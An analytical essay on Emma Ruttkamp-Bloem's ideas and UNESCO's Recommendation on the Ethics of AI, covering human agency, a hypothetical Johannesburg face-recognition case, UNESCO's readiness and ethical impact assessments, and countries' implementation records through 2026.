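Applying the principles should produce trustworthiness, which Ruttkamp-Bloem called a "socio-technical concept" in the 2021 interview with the Rathenau Instituut, meaning that it depends on people and institutions as well as on the technology. To be trustworthy in her sense, a system must be accurate and robust, and its makers must respect the users, which she connected with privacy, human oversight and inclusion. Companies have to earn trust in every context and keep earning it. A government could meet every technical requirement for fairness and accountability, and people might still feel unable to trust the system.

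She presented this as an African correction to a European focus on the technology. She overstated the contrast, since the European Commission's expert group also included human agency, privacy and diversity in its 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. Her account is more useful as a warning not to treat compliance as the same thing as trust.

UNESCO's wording requires that people have "good reason" to trust AI systems. This is a better test than asking only whether people feel trust, because a friendly chatbot can win the confidence of users it misleads. Respect, as Ruttkamp-Bloem describes it, would provide part of that good reason.

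### Agency and the reason for AI ethics

In her 2024 interview with TUM IEAI, Ruttkamp-Bloem divided AI ethics into a "what", a "how" and a "why". The "what" is values and principles. The "how" is the technical work of testing algorithms for qualities such as bias or transparency. The "why" is human agency, people's ability to direct their own lives, which AI should support and enhance so that everyone can have a life of well-being.

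The positive duties she places on governments and all AI actors follow from this. A negative duty would only require a company to refrain from deceiving its users, while a positive duty also requires it to make sure that its product does not gradually weaken their ability to decide for themselves. She includes a right not to be manipulated and a right "to be the person that you want to be". These rights go beyond the usual concern with accuracy and bias, because a system that treats all its users equally could still manipulate them.

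She also said that AI has always been meant to augment what it means to be human without harming the "core". This is historically doubtful, because the researchers who named the field in 1955 proposed to make machines simulate intelligence, not to augment people. The idea of a core is also hard to reconcile with her earlier work. In *Re-imagining Current AI Ethics Policy Debates* (2022), she criticised AI ethics, and policy-making above all, as "deeply Cartesian", a reference to Descartes's sharp separation of the mind from the physical world. She developed a notion of "extended moral agency" from the philosopher Andy Clark's view that human minds extend into the tools people use, and from Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek's work on how technology helps shape people and their values.

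If technology already helps to make people who they are, keeping AI outside a fixed human core is not enough to protect their agency. People would have to judge which influences help them to act for themselves. The oversight principle mostly avoids this difficulty by treating the human who decides as separate from the system that assists. But a supervisor who has relied on a system for years may have learned to see cases the way the system classifies them, which would make the final human decision less independent than it looks.

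### An illustration: street cameras in Johannesburg

Ruttkamp-Bloem told the Rathenau Instituut that Johannesburg was full of surveillance cameras. She hoped the Recommendation would encourage residents to ask what happens to the information and insist on an answer. In a hypothetical case, the city wants to add face recognition to its street cameras to find people wanted for armed robbery.

Proportionality comes first. Catching armed robbers is a legitimate aim, but the city also has to show that its method is proportional to that aim. The questionnaire in UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* asks whether officials have considered simpler forms of AI and options without an algorithm, such as better lighting or more patrols, and what limits they have placed on the project. Searching one camera's recordings after a robbery would be easier to justify than continuously scanning every face in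 the city.

The continuous scan might also be mass surveillance, which the Recommendation rules out but does not define. The city could argue that it is looking only for a short list of suspects, and residents could reply that it has to scan everyone to find them. In its questionnaire, UNESCO asks whether other people could adapt the system for mass surveillance, and then asks about safeguards. This is sensible, since the city's next government may want to use the system differently. But officials who answer that mass surveillance is the system's purpose get the same question about safeguards, when the right response would be to stop.

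The system must also be accurate. UNESCO cites research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that facial-analysis systems misclassified people with darker skin, particularly women, more often than others. In Johannesburg, such errors could affect most of the people the cameras record, and each false match could send the police after an innocent person.

Privacy requires a lawful basis for collecting, using, sharing, storing and deleting the images. The Recommendation mentions informed consent, but people cannot meaningfully consent to cameras on a street they have to use. The city would need another legal basis and a privacy assessment that considers the effects on society. It could design the system to immediately delete every face that does not match a suspect.

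Under the transparency principle, the city should tell people about the system. Anyone the police stop because of a match should be able to learn the reason and ask a member of staff to correct a mistake. If there are serious threats to human rights, the city may also have to share code or datasets. Here two principles conflict, because publishing the images would expose the people in them and publishing the list of suspects would warn the robbers.

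Oversight requires an officer who has the time and authority to reject the match, not just confirm it. The public also needs a body that can examine the whole programme. The city, the supplier and the officer each remain responsible for their own part.

The Recommendation gives reasonable guidance on the conflict between transparency and privacy. UNESCO says the level of transparency should suit the context and can be balanced against privacy, safety and security. The city could publish its rules, error rates and number of arrests, give an independent auditor access to the data, and keep the images and the list of suspects confidential.

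The conflict between privacy and protection from robbery is harder. UNESCO does not rank the ten principles and calls all of them desirable in themselves. Proportionality is the test for reconciling the others, and every compromise must respect human rights. But residents have a right to privacy and a right to security of person, so giving human rights precedence does not settle the conflict. UNESCO recommends that the people concerned work through such conflicts with social dialogue, ethical deliberation and impact assessment. Two cities could do all this in good faith and reach different decisions about the cameras.

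## From principles to government action, 2020 to 2026

In December 2020, three months after the expert group finished its first draft for UNESCO, Ruttkamp-Bloem published *The quest for actionable AI ethics*, a paper on why AI ethics guidelines seemed, on the whole, to have no significant impact on AI practices. She wrote that if this continued, trustworthy AI was in danger of becoming "nothing more than a nice ideal". She wanted guidance to be actionable, by which she means able to change what governments, companies and developers do.

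### What makes ethics actionable

Her paper recommends that people from several disciplines do concrete research on AI ethics together and base it on virtue ethics, a tradition in moral philosophy that starts from the character and habits of a good person rather than from rules or outcomes. For example, a rule may require developers to test a medical system for bias before release. Developers with good habits would also speak up if they noticed that the data included hardly any African patients, even if no rule mentioned this. Ruttkamp-Bloem wants all AI actors to take responsibility for what they do and to hold others accountable.

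She calls the outcome "AI ethics capital", meaning the up-to-date knowledge, skills and competence, drawn from several disciplines, of a country's individual AI actors. This capital forms their ethical habits and informs the country's guidelines, which should in turn help people live well with the technology. It differs from technical capacity, since a country could have excellent engineers but very little AI ethics capital.

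A conscientious developer can point out a problem, but her employer decides whether to delay the product. Ruttkamp-Bloem partly allows for this limit on what individual character can achieve by treating universities, civil society, policymakers and companies as connected, so pressure on the employer can also come from outside.

In her 2023 lecture in Trieste, Ruttkamp-Bloem said that actionable guidance must be concrete enough to make an impact, "firm and open enough to ensure adherence", and flexible enough to remain valid in the future. These conditions can conflict. For example, a limit on emissions in tonnes would be concrete and firm, but it could become useless within a few years, and a poor country might reject it from the start.

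UNESCO deals with this by keeping the Recommendation fairly general and putting the detail into separate assessment tools. Its staff can revise a questionnaire without asking every government to negotiate again. The Recommendation also treats a country's readiness to apply it as a "dynamic" status, so governments may start from different points.

### Four policy areas and her African cases

UNESCO writes in its catalogue description that the Recommendation's policy areas make it "exceptionally applicable". They include actions that a citizen could check. On gender, for example, governments should set aside public money for schemes that respond to women's needs and include a gender action plan in their national digital policies. According to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*, UNESCO also set up Women4EthicalAI, a network of experts who help governments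 and companies give women an equal part in designing and using AI.

Giving gender a separate policy area makes it more prominent than listing it among other rights. In *The Gender Code* (2025), the political scientist Jelena Cupać compared UNESCO's text with the EU's AI Act and other frameworks, and found a trend towards integrating gender into broader human rights frameworks. She studied how these instruments address gender, not whether women's position has improved.

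Under the Recommendation, governments should make sure that AI actors favour methods that use less data, energy and other resources. Nobody should use AI where the damage to the environment would be disproportionate. This is among the Recommendation's firmest provisions, but governments still have to decide what counts as disproportionate.

Under the data policy, governments should promote open data, for example through open repositories for publicly funded data and source code. They should also consider data trusts, which manage data on behalf of others. Under the policy area on education and research, they should encourage companies to let scientists use company data, especially in poorer countries.

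These provisions only partly address Ruttkamp-Bloem's complaint that Africans do not own the data foreign companies collect from them. Under the Recommendation, a Kenyan researcher might get access to Uber's records to study traffic, but Uber would still own the records and set the terms. Opening public data could even widen the gap between foreign and local companies, because foreign companies with more computing power can make more use of it.

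The Recommendation does even less for the West Africans who label traffic images for self-driving cars. Ruttkamp-Bloem stressed that they help to develop "a technology that they will never have access to". The data policy encourages standards for annotating datasets, but these are meant to document the data's properties and how the data were gathered, and do not cover the annotators' pay.

Her Tanzanian case, a medical app built on data from the Global North, fits the policy areas better. She said that its sellers presented it as the solution to all kinds of medical problems, but that it created many new ones. The Recommendation suggests that governments invest in diverse, high-quality datasets. Without a treaty or a new law, a health ministry could also refuse to buy an app until the seller shows that it works for local patients.

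### Why capacity building comes first

Ruttkamp-Bloem considers capacity building the most important policy action for Africa, because people cannot discuss the ethics of AI if they do not know what AI is. Under the Recommendation's policy area on education, governments should provide AI literacy at all levels and teach the skills it depends on, from reading and numeracy to coding.

She doubts that ordinary public awareness campaigns are enough. In Africa, these campaigns reach people in cities, but even there they miss the poorest. People who have no electricity and have never seen a mobile phone often do not care about AI because they have more urgent needs. She argues that AI will still affect their lives and may marginalise them further.

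Her model is Rwanda's Digital Ambassadors Programme. The government pays for graduates and young entrepreneurs to go to rural communities, where they teach digital skills in local languages, using locally relevant content. In 2021 she said South Africa was trying to introduce something similar.

African governments seem to share her priority. In a 2021 UNESCO survey, 32 African countries asked for help building human and institutional capacity in AI, while 21 asked for help setting standards. But learning to use a phone does not give a villager any influence over the company that collects her data. She also needs an authority that will act on her complaint, so training citizens and building institutions have to go together.

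### How the assessments work

UNESCO built two tools to help governments apply the Recommendation and launched both on 13 December 2022, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Prague. The readiness assessment examines a whole country, and the ethical impact assessment examines a single AI system.

The readiness assessment proceeds roughly as follows:

1. UNESCO and the government agree on a work plan, on who will take part and on who will do what.
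2. Researchers collect information on five dimensions of readiness. UNESCO's staff turned these dimensions into specific indicators, with guidance from an expert group.
3. The team consults AI experts, data scientists and other interested groups in the country about their priorities and concerns.
4. A report identifies gaps in laws and institutions and recommends policies.
5. UNESCO offers support in filling the gaps, and the government decides what to do.

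UNESCO (2025) gave examples of the results in a contribution to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development:

| Dimension | Country | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Chile | Ministries had trouble coordinating on data, and there were no policies on AI and the environment |
| Social and cultural | Senegal | Women made up fewer than 30% of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics |
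| Scientific and educational | South Africa | 15% of the population had basic computer skills, compared with about 44% worldwide |
| Economic | Indonesia | The country spent 0.2% of GDP on research and development |
| Technical and infrastructural | Kenya | 17% of people in rural areas had internet connections, compared with 44% in urban areas |

The Kenyan and South African figures support Ruttkamp-Bloem's view that capacity comes first. Evidence from Senegal complicates her account of the Tanzanian app. Farming tools and environmental models failed in rural Senegal because developers had trained them only on data from urban, French-speaking regions. Replacing data from the Global North with African data would not have been enough, since the same exclusion can happen within a country.

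An ethical impact assessment should begin before a public authority builds or buys a system. Officials describe the system and its purpose, and explain why they need AI for it. They work out whom the system could affect and how to involve those people. For each of the Recommendation's principles, they then note the possible harms and the safeguards against them. If the safeguards are too weak, officials should change or abandon the project. The authority should keep monitoring the system once it is in use and, where appropriate, publish the assessment.

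The main weakness is that officials who want a system may also assess it. The Recommendation therefore encourages governments to consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer, as India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement* notes. By November 2025 UNESCO was piloting both tools in an 18-country project with European Commission funding. The same project supports a network of AI ethics experts whom UNESCO can send to countries that need help.

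### The record up to December 2026

UNESCO's best-known figure for the Recommendation's reach is 70 countries, but its officials have used the figure for two different claims. In Mail & Guardian's *From code to cooperation* (2025), Gabriela Ramos, who had led UNESCO's work on the Recommendation and was then a candidate for director-general, wrote that the Recommendation was "already guiding national strategies in more than 70 countries". Five months later, UNESCO reported that the readiness assessment was "currently being implemented in over 70 countries". This is a much weaker claim, because a government can take part in an assessment without changing its strategy.

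The number of completed assessments is smaller. Besides the five countries in the table, at least three have reports:

- Bangladesh, whose report UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) appeared in November 2025.
- India, which presented its report at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026).
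- El Salvador, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*.

Eight is a minimum, and the real total is probably much higher. Other countries have only just begun. Kazakhstan launched its assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

Evidence of changed laws is harder to find. Ramos names South Africa among the first countries to implement the Recommendation, but she mentions no South African law or government practice that changed as a result. UNESCO's account of the country's assessment describes problems, including economic inequality, job losses from automation and a shortage of AI businesses, but does not link them to any reform.

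Saudi Arabia has made more specific claims. Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026) reports that Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads the country's data and AI authority, said Saudi Arabia issued AI ethics principles in 2022 in line with the Recommendation, and in 2026 introduced a national framework for managing AI risks and a system of AI ethics labels. He also mentioned the country's personal data protection law, but Saudi Arabia adopted it in September 2021, two months before the Recommendation. These are the government's own claims, and issuing principles does not show that officials or companies follow them.

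In a smaller example from Belgium, UNESCO's AI ethics team worked with the Flemish government's AI experts and a research centre on a shared vision of how the Flemish administration should govern AI, according to Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat*. The vision may influence how officials work, but it is not a law either.

Few of these accounts come from anyone independent of UNESCO or the governments concerned. The Global Center on AI Governance publishes an index of responsible AI that covers 138 countries, including 41 in Africa, and bases its benchmarks on human rights. But the Center led UNESCO's readiness assessments in nine African countries in 2024, so it is not fully independent of UNESCO. Even a fully independent index of this kind would not show whether a government acted because of the Recommendation or would have acted anyway.

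More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended the fourth Global Forum, held in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026. After a closed ministerial meeting on 15 September, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and a Riyadh-based AI ethics centre called ICAIRE issued a joint statement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026).

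The statement calls for continued use of the Recommendation and for more UNESCO support to countries writing national strategies. According to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), it emphasises developing countries, notably in Africa, and unequal access to AI infrastructure. Ruttkamp-Bloem shares these priorities. None of the points in the allAfrica report commits a government to a deadline, a sum of money or a new law.

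At the forum, UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, said that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Alghamdi wanted countries to share principles and adapt their policies to national priorities and cultures. Ruttkamp-Bloem has argued for something similar, but she wants communities to interpret the principles, while Alghamdi spoke for a government.

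The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, after the other members had adopted the Recommendation, and announced in July 2025 that it would withdraw at the end of December 2026. In her lecture, Ruttkamp-Bloem pointed out that groups in the United States and China file the large majority of AI patents. Once the United States leaves, UNESCO will have no member government with direct authority over most of the leading American AI companies.

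### The objection that nobody has to comply

Journalists raised the Recommendation's lack of binding force as soon as governments adopted it. UNESCO officials replied that member states knew the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). This hardly answers the objection, because companies did not agree to anything, and a state can agree that the world needs rules and still ignore them when they become inconvenient.

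There are better arguments for soft law. *Shaping the Future of AI*, from the development research programme K4D, notes that states can adopt non-binding rules faster and adapt them more easily to new technology. More states join because breaking the rules carries no built-in penalty, but this also makes it easy for reluctant governments to join and then do nothing. A contributor to *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, a series from BIICL, a British institute of international law, expects soft law to shape later regulation. The Recommendation would then be a source of binding rules, and its success would depend on how many governments write them.

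UNESCO can also apply some pressure through publicity. Audrey Azoulay, its director-general in 2021, said the organisation would ask states to report regularly on their progress, according to Beijing Normal University's *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议*. A government that cares about its reputation may not want to report that it has done nothing, but others can send a flattering report or none.

Ruttkamp-Bloem's own reply depends less on governments' goodwill. She told the Rathenau Instituut that she would love to see a concerted effort to show that AI's impact on humanity is regulated wherever it occurs. Until then, she relies on citizens who know enough to ask questions and insist on answers, and on AI actors who hold each other accountable. Capacity building is therefore also her method of enforcement. But she warned in Trieste that growing inequality would make people less likely to comply with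 regulation.

This reply works best where citizens can vote, sue or complain to a free press. Well-informed citizens can do much less where the government punishes its critics, and such a government is also the least likely to apply the Recommendation on its own. A willing government's strongest tool against foreign companies is probably its own budget. If a ministry buys only systems that have passed an ethical impact assessment, suppliers have to comply to win the contract, even though the Recommendation does not bind them. Small countries have less of this power unless they buy together.

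In The RegulatingAI Podcast's *UNESCO’s AI Ethics Framework* (2025), Sanjay Puri asked Ruttkamp-Bloem whether Africa would develop its own AI regulations or rely on those of others, such as the European Union, and why data sovereignty matters. On 5 November 2026 she gave a keynote lecture, *AI Ethics as Design for Resistance* (2026), at Wageningen University in the Netherlands.
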